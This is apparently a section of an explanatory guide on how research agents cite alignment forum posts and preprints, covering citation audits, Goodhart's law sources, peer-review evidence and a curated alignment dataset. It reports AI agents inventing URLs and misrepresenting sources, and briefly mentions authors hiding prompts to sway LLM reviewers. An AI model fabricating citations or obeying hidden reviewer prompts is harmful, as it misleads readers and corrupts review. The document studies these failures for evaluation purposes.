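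For alignment research, the equivalent of a missing price might be whether a post contains an experiment, a proof or an original definition. A search tool could show this in the snippet, or the agent could open the page before judging it. If a developer prefers an instruction, "Alignment Forum posts often contain the first statement of a theoretical idea" seems more promising than "the place of publication does not matter". Both suggestions are extrapolations from shopping, and the researchers tested neither with scholarly searches.

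### Commercial agents and how to test them

The published rewards come from academic groups and company researchers who trained fairly small open models, so they don't show how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train their commercial research agents. Anthropic already had a judge of source quality in 2025, and a company could quite easily turn such a judge into a reward. That makes the popular explanation plausible for commercial agents, but nothing in Anthropic's account confirms it.

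The behaviour of commercial models doesn't settle the question either. The 12 models Song and colleagues studied came from several companies and mostly agreed on which sites to favour. Of the 12 sites the study highlights across shopping, hotels and scholarly work, only Amazon and eBay were favoured by some models and disfavoured by others. The agreement could come from similar pretraining text, similar graders at several companies, or real differences in quality between sites.

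Evaluators can still separate the effect of instructions from the effect of training by repeating the earlier address test under different system prompts, with everything else unchanged. In this invented example, the percentages show how often an agent uses the same texts under each address:

| System prompt | arXiv | Alignment Forum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on sources | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
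| "Use authoritative sources" | 64% | 44% | 20 points |
| "Forum posts often contain the original argument" | 58% | 55% | 3 points |

The 8 points in the first row come from the model, since the prompt gives no advice on sources. The request for authority adds 12 points and the sentence about Forum posts removes 5. With 60 texts and as much variation between texts as in the earlier example, the evaluator could be confident of the increase. The 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −3 to 13 points, so the evaluator couldn't yet claim that the third prompt helps.

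If a company keeps its product's prompt secret but offers direct access to the model, the evaluator can compare the product with the same model under a neutral prompt. A preference that appears in both probably comes from training, while one that appears only in the product probably comes from its instructions or search tools.

To find out which stage of training causes the preference, researchers need versions of a model from before and after each stage. Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared four versions that would suit this test: the original Qwen3-8B, the model after training on demonstrations, the model after reinforcement learning on final reports, and the model with added credit for individual steps. If the arXiv advantage first appeared after the demonstrations, the request for "authoritative evidence" would be a likely cause. If it appeared only in the last version, the credit for individual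 steps would be the cause, and the team could remove the phrase about stronger sources and train again to see whether the advantage disappears.

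## Checking whether posts and preprints are cited correctly

In the invented example, the agent wrongly cited two of the six forum posts it used and one of the 16 preprints. To detect such errors, an evaluator has to compare each citation with the page it points to, and sometimes with an older page that the report doesn't mention.

### An idea that moved from a post to a paper

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Alignment researchers worry that an AI system trained to maximise a measurable proxy for a goal will do well on the proxy but badly on the goal.

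On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong. He proposed that there are "(at least) four different mechanisms" behind the law:

- Regressional: an imperfect proxy contains some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing to raise the goal.
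- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the normal correlation may not hold.
- Adversarial: other agents learn what the proxy is and exploit it for their own goals.

The following March, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, expanded the post into a preprint. They state that Garrabrant introduced the four categories, and they divide all but the regressional one into subcategories. The post contains none of these subcategories, so the right citation depends on the exact claim:

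| Claim in a report | Work to cite |
|---|---|
| Statistical patterns tend to collapse under pressure for control | Goodhart's 1975 paper |
| There are at least four kinds of Goodhart effect | Garrabrant's post |
| Extremal effects can come from an oversimplified model or from a change in the underlying relationship | Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint |
| If only the regressional effect is present, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice | Garrabrant's post |

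An agent that cited the preprint for all four claims would credit the wrong work for three of them. The mistake is easy to miss because Garrabrant is an author of both the post and the preprint.

### Whether the address exists

The evaluator should open each cited address and, if it doesn't load, look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the agent may have invented the address, but a small blog can also disappear before anyone archives it. Searching for the exact title and author helps tell these cases apart.

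An old address can fail even though the work is still online. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the post at an old lesserwrong.com address. If that address stopped working, a link checker would report a dead citation, but readers could still find the post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong.

A catalogue entry doesn't prove that a work exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper that other papers had cited. The evaluator therefore needs to see the work itself.

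### Whether it is the right work and version

Next, the evaluator compares the title, author and date in the citation with those on the page. Small errors are common even for papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three models with web search on reference entries for 931 papers, but did not test posts. Details from a preprint, conference or journal version were all accepted as correct. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so citations of new alignment preprints may be especially prone to errors.

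Posts can also be miscited because several people can write on one page. Under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a separate post about Garrabrant's categories, a commenter calls adversarial Goodhart "less clear than the other modes". The commenter mentions having written the paper "with Scott", so this is evidently Manheim. An agent that credited the remark to the post's author would present a researcher's assessment of his own work as someone else's criticism.

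An agent may also cite a summary instead of the original. Garrabrant announced the preprint on MIRI's blog in *New paper* (2018). The announcement is a good source for how the preprint came about, but not for the definitions of the subcategories. The same problem occurs with papers. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) gives an error rate of 20% for published citations, but takes the figure from earlier research, so anyone using the figure should find and cite that research.

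Authors can revise a post long after publication. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The author later added a section that, according to the author, arguably resolves some of the confusion expressed at the end of the post. An agent that used an old copy could report this confusion as unresolved. The evaluator should note the date of any edits and check archived copies for earlier versions.

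Preprints change too. The February 2019 text of Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint is its fourth version, so anyone checking whether a particular subcategory existed in March 2018 has to open the first version.

### Whether the page supports the sentence

Many sentences make more than one claim. The evaluator should find the passage that supports each claim and check that the numbers, conditions and expressions of doubt match. If a sentence has two citations, the evaluator should check both, because a good source can make a bad one easy to miss. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical questions, 73% of the adequately grounded answers that cited a wrong paper also cited a paper that supported the answer.

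An agent can easily report a post's conjecture as a finding. Garrabrant writes "I propose", allows for more than four mechanisms and says he can't think of a good AI example of the causal one. The sentence "Garrabrant showed that AI systems fail in four ways" therefore misrepresents him, even though the link works and the page is about the right subject. "Garrabrant proposed at least four mechanisms" would be more accurate.

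The agent may also have read a damaged copy. One text copy of the Goodhart post from GreaterWrong is missing its mathematical symbols, so the regressional model begins "When is equal to , where is some noise". The original post uses U for the proxy and V for the goal, while the preprint uses M and G. If an agent filled the gaps with the preprint's formula and cited the post, it would attribute the wrong notation to the post.

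Crossposts can make support look stronger than it is. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, and the Nonlinear Library podcast published a text-to-speech reading of it. An agent that cited all four for the claim that "several sources identify four mechanisms" would be counting one text four times. Adding the preprint and MIRI's announcement would not provide independent support either, because Garrabrant co-wrote the preprint and wrote the announcement.

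If a number is missing from the cited page, the evaluator should look for it in the other pages the agent opened. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values in the agent's own files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Those files recorded experiments, but an agent that has read a post and a paper on the same topic could mix up their numbers in the same way.

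A language model can do a first round of these checks if it checks each claim against its source separately. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models often overstated how much of a research question an earlier paper had answered. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of 34 such claims in one set of questions. A person should still check the most important claims, since a model can also miss an error.

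### Where the idea first appeared

A citation can pass the other checks and still credit the wrong work. For example, the claim "Manheim and Garrabrant introduced four kinds of Goodhart effect in 2018" gets both the credit and the date wrong, but an evaluator who reads only the Goodhart preprint will find support for it, because the preprint describes all four mechanisms.

The preprint expands an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, according to its introduction. Phrases such as "builds on" and "introduced by" are worth looking for in any paper that an agent credits with an idea. The evaluator should then open the earlier work, confirm that it contains the same idea, and check that the author did not add it in a later edit. Searching for the idea's name among earlier results may also find older versions that the paper doesn't mention.

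This search can go back a long way. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is also known as "tails come apart", and cite a 2014 LessWrong post by Gregory Lewis. They add that Campbell's law, a similar principle about social statistics, arguably came before Goodhart's. But neither Lewis nor Campbell wrote the four-part classification, so the evaluator has to decide exactly which idea the sentence is about. "The earliest source found" is usually a safer description than "the first".

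A report that discusses the logit lens may need to cite both a post and a later paper. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits nostalgebraist's post and reports that the method is unreliable on some models. The report should cite the post for who introduced the method and the paper for how reliable it is.

### What three citation audits found

Large audits automate some of these checks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited URLs exist in ten models' and agents' answers to the DeepResearch Bench questions, and in three models' answers to questions across 32 academic and professional fields. It counted a URL as invented if the link failed and the Wayback Machine had no copy.

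Across the ten systems, 5–18% of addresses failed and 3–13% counted as invented. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the research agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, so the difference doesn't show that research agents in general invent more addresses.

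Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, but they acknowledge that a real page would count as invented if nobody had archived it. This could make agents that cite small personal blogs look worse than they are.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) also checked whether cited pages supported the claims. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, extracted the citations with software and fetched each cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claims. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were judged on topic, but only 39–77% were judged to support the claims.

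Some of these failures may come from the method. When a citation appeared at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the agent meant it to support only the last one. The judge also counted any claim it was unsure about as a failure.

Accuracy fell when the agents searched more. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Longer searches may also lead agents to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, telling agents to search longer for missing posts could lead to more citation errors.

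Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. They divided each answer into statements and had a language model judge which of the listed sources supported each statement. They then calculated two scores:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all statement–source pairs in which the source supports the statement

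In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are correct and there are ten supporting pairs, so accuracy is 57% and thoroughness is 40%. The results for the research modes show how far apart the two scores can be:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% |
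| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% |

YouChat ARI cited nearly every listed source that supported a statement, but most of its citations were wrong. Copilot's citations were correct more often, but it failed to cite most of the listed sources that supported its statements. The judge agreed only moderately with people on 100 test cases (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

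This audit also shows why an evaluator should check which version of a paper an agent cites. In the table in the *DeepTRACE* (2025) preprint, every research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. A later version adds YouChat ARI, which gave one-sided answers to 0% of them. Both versions also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text, so an agent could copy either number accurately and still be wrong.

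### No measured error rate for forum posts

None of the three audits reports errors by source type. Onweller and colleagues give results by model and search depth, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues by system, and Rao and colleagues by model and field.

Rao and colleagues treat Reddit separately only because it limits automated visits. Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses in the 32-field test. The researchers opened some of these by hand and then counted them all as working, which gave the model an overall failure rate of 8.5%. If every Reddit address had failed, the rate would have been 26.7%. The gap between the two rates shows how much the result depends on this assumption, but it doesn't measure how often the model invented Reddit addresses.

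The closest comparison is in *OpenBioRQ*, where 20.3% of citations to clinical-trial registries pointed to the wrong record, compared with 13.0% of citations to PubMed papers. This suggests error rates can vary by type of source, though trial registries have little in common with forums.

Agents plausibly miscite forum posts more often than papers, but nobody has measured this. Posts have comments, edits and crossposts that can confuse an agent, and their citation details are less standardised. However, agents can usually read a whole forum post for free, while a publisher may give them only an abstract. In Rao and colleagues' 32-field test, sites blocked the automated check for 6.6–17.0% of each model's URLs, mostly at academic publishers. arXiv preprints don't have this problem, so forum posts could compare differently with preprints than with journal articles.

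If agents miscited 20% of posts and 10% of preprints, an evaluator would need about 200 citations of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if errors cluster within reports, as omissions can.

### Scoring errors separately from omissions

An evaluator can adapt the two DeepTRACE scores to whole works. The omission rate is the share of works on the reference list that the agent didn't use. The miscitation rate is the share of its citations that contain an error. For the invented example, the scores are:

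| | Forum posts | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| On the reference list | 25 | 25 |
| Used in the report | 6 | 16 |
| Omission rate | 76% | 36% |
| Cited wrongly | 2 | 1 |
| Miscitation rate | 33% | 6% |
| Recall | 16% | 60% |

If the agent cites each listed work once, the scores combine as follows:

recall = (1 − omission rate) × (1 − miscitation rate)

Correcting both faulty citations would raise recall for forum posts from 16% to 24%. If the agent instead cited all 25 posts but still miscited a third of them, recall would be 67%, so omission lowers recall more than miscitation does. The miscitation rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 10–70% for posts and 1–28% for preprints.

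In a real report, the miscitation rate should include citations of works outside the reference list, since an agent can misrepresent those too. The evaluator should also record the kind of error, because a wrong year matters less than a false claim.

When an agent credits a paper for a post's idea, the score depends on whether the agent opened the post. If it opened the Goodhart post, used the four categories and cited only the preprint, the evaluator should record a miscitation and count the post as used. If it never opened the post, the evaluator should record the post as an omission and still mark the preprint citation as crediting the wrong source. In both cases, the evaluator should record the source type of the work that deserved the credit. Otherwise the error will be counted only under preprints, and the results will understate how often agents fail to credit forum posts.

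Agents can do badly at both finding papers and reading them in the same task. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents on finding older papers about a heart protein and extracting measurements from them. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers that experts had chosen. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.9% extraction accuracy, and GPT-5.5 averaged 37.1%. A developer could not tell from a single combined score whether to improve the search or the reading.

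Each kind of citation error needs its own score because a tool that fixes one kind may do nothing for another. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker called urlhealth, the share of broken links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested a tool that retrieves reference entries from existing records, which raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

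Neither tool would detect a missing post, a conjecture presented as a finding or a paper credited with a post's idea. To catch claims that their sources don't support, the developer could add a separate check of each claim against its source. In a system with several agents, it also helps to know which one introduced a citation error, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for finding out. For example, if a subagent drops the words "I propose" from its notes on Garrabrant's post, the agent that writes the report can't restore them without opening the post again.

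## Deciding how much weight work without peer review should get

In the invented example, the agent used half of the forum posts and almost three-quarters of the preprints it opened. The difference is a fault only if the posts deserved more use. The reference list can't show whether they did, because it contains what a complete search should find, and a good report leaves some of that out.

An evaluator can ask two specialists to read the 12 posts and 22 preprints that the agent opened, with site names, votes and comments removed, and mark the works that a good answer needed. One specialist should use the forums regularly and the other should not know them, because a regular user may recognise the posts and share the community's opinion of them. If the specialists agree that the answer needed seven of the posts (58%) and 16 of the preprints (73%), then about 14 of the 23 points of difference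 reflect the works themselves, and only about 8 count against the agent. The evaluator should also compare the agent's choices with the specialists' one by one, since an agent can use the right number of posts and still pick the wrong ones.

An agent can also cite a post without believing its claims, for example by describing a proposal as a proposal. Doubts about a post should therefore often lead the agent to reword the sentence rather than remove the citation.

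### Reasons to trust posts less

People often ask a research agent for a report because they can't judge the technical work themselves. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the EA Forum, defends peer review with such readers in mind, arguing that decision-makers lack the time, and often the ability, to evaluate every piece of technical work. Many communities have looked for the best way to solve this problem, and peer review spread to what the author thinks is every academic discipline. Someone who wants to rely on forum votes and comments instead has to explain why they would work better.

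Forum comments may not be a reliable check on technical details. In the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one commenter predicted, without much confidence, that forum reviews would engage poorly with details. The commenter thought existing comments already had this problem, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details.

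Votes on posts show what the alignment community likes, and that community is small. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers, funders and laboratory staff who live and work close together in a few cities, where groupthink can pass for truth. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. If an agent finds ten approving posts, they may therefore reflect one community's shared opinion rather than ten independent judgments.

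But Transformer also quotes researchers who make the same complaint about papers on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They say most of those papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community. If they are right, relying on papers instead of posts doesn't avoid the problem.

Authors can change a post after someone cites it, and they don't have to mark the change, though some do. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review*, an EA Forum post from May 2026, includes a correction that names the commenter who caught the error and gives the time of the change to the minute.

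Forums are also easy to abuse. Anyone can open a LessWrong account, a language model can write a plausible technical post in minutes, and a few extra accounts can upvote it. Schuster and colleagues found that models give more weight to a statement they see twice, so someone could also copy a false claim to several sites. Membership rules make this harder on the Alignment Forum. It is unknown how often anyone has tried this on alignment topics.

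Laboratory posts have a different weakness, because the company decides what appears. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but if they are accurate, the posts a laboratory publishes can be a biased selection even when each post is correct.

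### Reasons not to

Peer reviewers miss many flaws. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three medical papers, each with nine major errors added on purpose. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine, or 29%. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages for the separate papers, which range from 2.58 to about 3. If two reviewers worked independently and each had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find about half. The real figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

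There seems to be no equivalent experiment with forum comments, so nobody knows whether commenters find more errors or fewer. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish*, a post urging alignment researchers to write for academic readers, had moved from neuroscience to publishing on the site. They considered its structure far superior to a journal's, because experts discuss journal articles in private and posts in public. A research agent can rarely read a journal's referee reports, but it can read a post's comments. If it reads only the post, it misses the closest thing the post has to a review.

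Machine-learning conferences are also open to manipulation. According to Transformer, overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT, authors have used hidden prompts to try to get favourable reviews from a language model, and the conference ICML has had to forbid both.

The evidence on preprints is fairly reassuring, though it comes from medicine. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints. Most of those that reached a journal differed substantially from the journal version in outcomes, analysis, sample size or results, but the main conclusion usually stayed the same. Small trials and those with a high risk of bias were less likely to reach a journal. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* found only trivial differences in the estimated effects of most drug treatments, although one trial's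 result changed direction. It also cites a less reassuring study by Oikonomidi and colleagues, which found significant changes to results and to the abstract's conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs. An agent can probably rely more safely on a preprint's main conclusion than on its exact figures.

### What a missing review tells a reader

How much to discount a post depends partly on why it hasn't passed peer review. Rejection by referees is a reason to doubt a post, but if the author never submitted it, the lack of review is very weak evidence about its quality.

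Suppose 100 of 200 works are sound and 100 are not, and referees accept 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. If every author submits, the unapproved works include 20 sound ones and 70 unsound ones, so only 22% are sound. Now suppose one author in ten submits, regardless of quality. The unapproved works then include 92 sound ones and 97 unsound ones, so 49% are sound, close to the 50% among all 200. In both cases, an approved work has a 73% chance of being sound. So when few authors submit, passing peer review is still a reason to trust a paper more, but not having passed it is barely a reason to trust a post less.

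These rates are invented, and posts may start from a lower one because posting takes so little effort. Still, the debate over publishing posts as papers suggests that many authors never submit their work. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, reports that alignment researchers outside universities told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers and were too busy to learn. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world."

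None of these reasons concerns the quality of the work. One commenter under *Publish or perish* thought that aiming at machine-learning conferences would cut some researchers' useful output by half or more. Another wrote that people easily mistake their work for progress when referees would quickly show that it duplicates research they haven't read. Krueger himself speculated that staying out of journals lets researchers avoid competition, which other commenters found implausible. If the second commenter is right, researchers with weak work submit it less often, and the lack of review is stronger evidence against the work than in the example above.

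A preprint shows that an author did some extra work, but part of that work is formatting. David Manheim has estimated that turning the Goodhart post into a preprint took about a hundred hours, including work on diagrams, typesetting and the points on which he disagreed with Garrabrant. In the *Publish or perish* discussion he calls the effort clearly worthwhile. arXiv twice rejected an analysis by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, of grokking, the sudden improvement of a small network long after it has memorised its training examples. It rejected a printed copy of his post because it was a blog post, then rejected a properly typeset version. arXiv now also turns away many essays and surveys, so an agent can't treat a missing arXiv copy as a sign of poor work.

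### What medicine loses by leaving grey literature out

Medical researchers have measured how ignoring grey literature affects reviews. They take existing meta-analyses, which combine several trials of a treatment into one estimate, and compare the trials published in journals with the rest.

Studies that compare published trials with grey trials often report the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of recovery are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering, and an odds ratio divides the odds with treatment by the odds without it. If published trials give an odds ratio of 1.65 and grey trials give 1.50, dividing the first by the second gives 1.10, which means the treatment looks better in the published trials.

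The original study most often cited is *Does the inclusion of grey literature influence estimates of intervention effectiveness reported in meta-analyses?* by McAuley, Pham and colleagues (2000). They randomly selected 135 meta-analyses and found grey literature in 38 of the 115 they could assess. They concluded that leaving it out may exaggerate a treatment's effect by 12% on average. Hopewell, McDonald and colleagues (2007) combined three such studies for Cochrane in *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions*. The largest comparison is *Association Between Publication Characteristics and Treatment Effect Estimates* (2018), which drew on 5,659 trials. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles have unclear impact*, by Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), reports the ratios for McAuley's study and a 2003 study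 by Egger and colleagues.

| Study | Trials compared | Ratio, published to grey or unpublished (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| McAuley and colleagues | 467 trials | 1.15 (1.04–1.28) |
| Egger and colleagues | 783 trials | 1.07 (0.98–1.15) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Three earlier studies combined | 1.09 (1.03–1.16) |
| *Association Between Publication Characteristics and Treatment Effect Estimates* | Trials in 174 meta-analyses | 1.11 (1.02–1.22) |

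The last study's published ratio, 0.90 (0.82–0.98), has the numerator and denominator swapped relative to the others, so the table shows its inverse. The rows aren't independent, because Hopewell and colleagues probably included the two older studies.

A ratio of 1.10 is a modest distortion. If 40% of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 1.50 means that 50% recover with treatment. Multiplying that odds ratio by 1.10 gives 1.65, which means that 52% recover. But 1.10 is an average, and the distortion varies widely between topics. In 72% of Egger's 60 meta-analyses, removing the grey literature changed the estimate by less than 5%. At the extremes, removing it lowered the apparent benefit by 28% and raised the apparent benefit by 24%.

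In *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012) added unpublished data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 41 estimates of how well a drug worked. Nineteen estimates fell, 19 rose and three stayed the same, although the researchers had expected the drugs to look worse. Aripiprazole's estimated effect fell by 53% on one psychiatric scale and rose by 166% on another.

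Antidepressants are a much worse case. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's assessments of trials with what journals published. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive (51%), and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published only 14, and 11 of these conveyed a positive outcome. A reader of the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%) and an average effect 32% larger than in the FDA's data. Su Golder and colleagues found that published versions of a study also contain fewer adverse events, and fewer kinds of them, than unpublished versions.

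Schmucker and colleagues conclude that leaving out grey literature inflates the result in only a minority of reviews. Their article passed peer review with two errors. They write that the 2007 Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues found larger effects in grey trials, when it found smaller ones. In the abstract, they also present a ratio of 1.34 as the result of Egger's project, but that figure covers only obstetrics and gynaecology, and the project's overall ratio was 1.07. An agent that trusted the article because it was peer reviewed would repeat both errors.

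### Why the lesson carries over only in part

Trials of one drug estimate the same quantity, so a researcher can add the missing trials and see how much the estimate changes. Definitions of goal-directedness can't be averaged, and the ratios above don't measure how much a report loses by leaving one out.

Work also stays out of journals for different reasons in medicine and alignment. In medicine, disappointing results are the least likely to be published, so published trials usually look better than unpublished ones. Alignment researchers skip journals mainly to save time, so an agent that ignores their posts misses theory and criticism, but the evidence it keeps isn't predictably skewed towards favourable results. If the former OpenAI employees are right, AI companies may have a problem closer to the one in medicine, but searching for more posts can't fix it because the unfavourable results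 never appear anywhere.

The FDA had a record of all 74 antidepressant trials, so Turner and colleagues could count the ones that were never published. Alignment research has no register of experiments, so nobody can tell how many failed ones went unreported.

Schmucker and colleagues recommend that reviewers who include grey literature repeat the analysis without it and see whether the result changes. A research agent can do the same by drafting its conclusion with and without the unreviewed sources. If the conclusion stays the same, it hardly matters that those sources weren't reviewed. If the conclusion depends on one post, the report should say so and explain why the post is credible.

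### A rule for each type of claim

The same work can be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A fixed preference for certain web addresses, such as the one Song and colleagues measured, doesn't account for this difference.

| Type of claim | Evidence to look for | What peer review adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who had an idea first | The earliest dated text, an archived copy and a search for older versions | Almost nothing |
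| A conceptual argument | Every step and assumption, and the best objections in comments and later work | Some help, mainly for readers who can't follow the steps |
| An experimental result | Methods, data, code, number of runs and, best of all, a repetition by someone else | A modest reason for more confidence |
| What someone believes | The person's own words, with their date and context | Nothing |

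By this rule, a forum experiment that another group has repeated deserves more weight than a refereed one that nobody can rerun.

Garrabrant's Goodhart post, which the later preprint credits, is strong evidence that Garrabrant published the ideas first. It is also the best source for what Garrabrant believed at the time. But it reports no experiment, so it is not evidence that AI systems in practice fail in the ways it describes.

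Its conceptual claims need checking one at a time, and a reader can do this without knowing where the post appeared. Take the claim that if only the regressional effect is present, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. Let the proxy U equal the goal V plus an independent error X. If V and X follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ²ᵥ and σ²ₓ, the expected value of the goal for an option with proxy score u is:

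E[V | U = u] = u × σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₓ)

This rises with u, so the option with the highest score is the best bet, even though its true value will usually be lower than its score. With equal variances, an option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5.

The claim doesn't hold for every kind of error. Suppose an option's score is V + X, where the value V is either 0 or 1 and the error X is either 0 or 10. An option that scores 10 must have V = 0, while an option that scores 1 must have V = 1, so the option with the lower score is better. A careful report would cite the post for the claim, add the condition about the error, and look at the objections, including Manheim's comment on the adversarial type.

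The DeepTRACE preprint on citation accuracy needs a different kind of care because its main claims are measurements. An agent might cite it for the accuracy of Gemini's research mode, but its table and text give different numbers. Without the underlying data to show which is right, the preprint supports nothing more precise than "roughly 40–50% in an audit from August 2025." The date matters because Google may have changed the system since then.

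The preprint's distinction between accuracy and thoroughness is conceptual, and readers can check it against the preprint's worked example. But the preprint alone couldn't support an agent's claim that the distinction is new. The two scores closely resemble precision and recall, which researchers have used to evaluate search systems for decades.

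## Adding a curated collection of alignment writing

In the invented example, the agent lost 13 of the 25 forum posts before reading them, 12 because of the search index, the queries or page access. A developer may be able to recover those 12 by adding a second search tool that covers a curated collection, a searchable set of documents that people have chosen for one field. Advice on how to judge posts can't recover them, because the agent never had their text.

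### The Alignment Research Dataset

The obvious candidate is the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, maintained by volunteers at AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI risk. It grew out of the collection behind *Researching Alignment Research*, a paper intended to help newcomers. The paper argues that alignment researchers spread their ideas across many media to exchange them faster, which makes the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. The volunteers now keep their own copy of the program that gathers the documents. Their education project, Stampy, has a chatbot that answers questions with information from the dataset.

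The maintainers count 14,271 documents in total, but they must update this count by hand when the data changes, so it may not match the current files exactly. They scrape some websites in full, including MIRI's site, Distill (an online machine-learning journal), Transformer Circuits (where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish) and the personal blogs of several alignment researchers. They take only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum, without stating how they select them. They also add individual documents from elsewhere, and anyone can suggest a source.

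The file sizes on the page for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* give a rough idea of the balance:

| Source | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 117 MB | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80.2 MB | 18% |
| Individual documents | 69.8 MB | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56.4 MB | 13% |
| Blogs | 56 MB | 13% |
| EA Forum | 28.7 MB | 7% |
| YouTube | 21.1 MB | 5% |
| Five smaller sources | 10.7 MB | 2% |

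The three forums together take up 38% of the total, and arXiv takes up 27%. Posts are usually shorter than papers, so they probably outnumber papers by more than these figures suggest. This balance is almost the reverse of that in an academic index such as OpenAlex, which has no document type for forum posts.

The maintainers guarantee only seven fields in every record: an identifier, a source, a title, the authors, the full text, an address and a publication date. Some records have more, including votes, a bibliography, a DOI, a journal reference and the date of the last change. An agent can use the journal reference to learn that an arXiv paper later passed peer review, and the date of the last change to learn that an author has revised a post.

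The "source" field is also too coarse for measuring recall by source type. Its "blogs" category includes both Google DeepMind's safety blog and the writer Gwern Branwen's personal site, so an evaluator has to add labels that distinguish laboratory posts from personal ones.

A record includes the number of comments on a post but not the comments themselves. An agent that used only this dataset could read Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy but not the comment in which Manheim questions the adversarial category.

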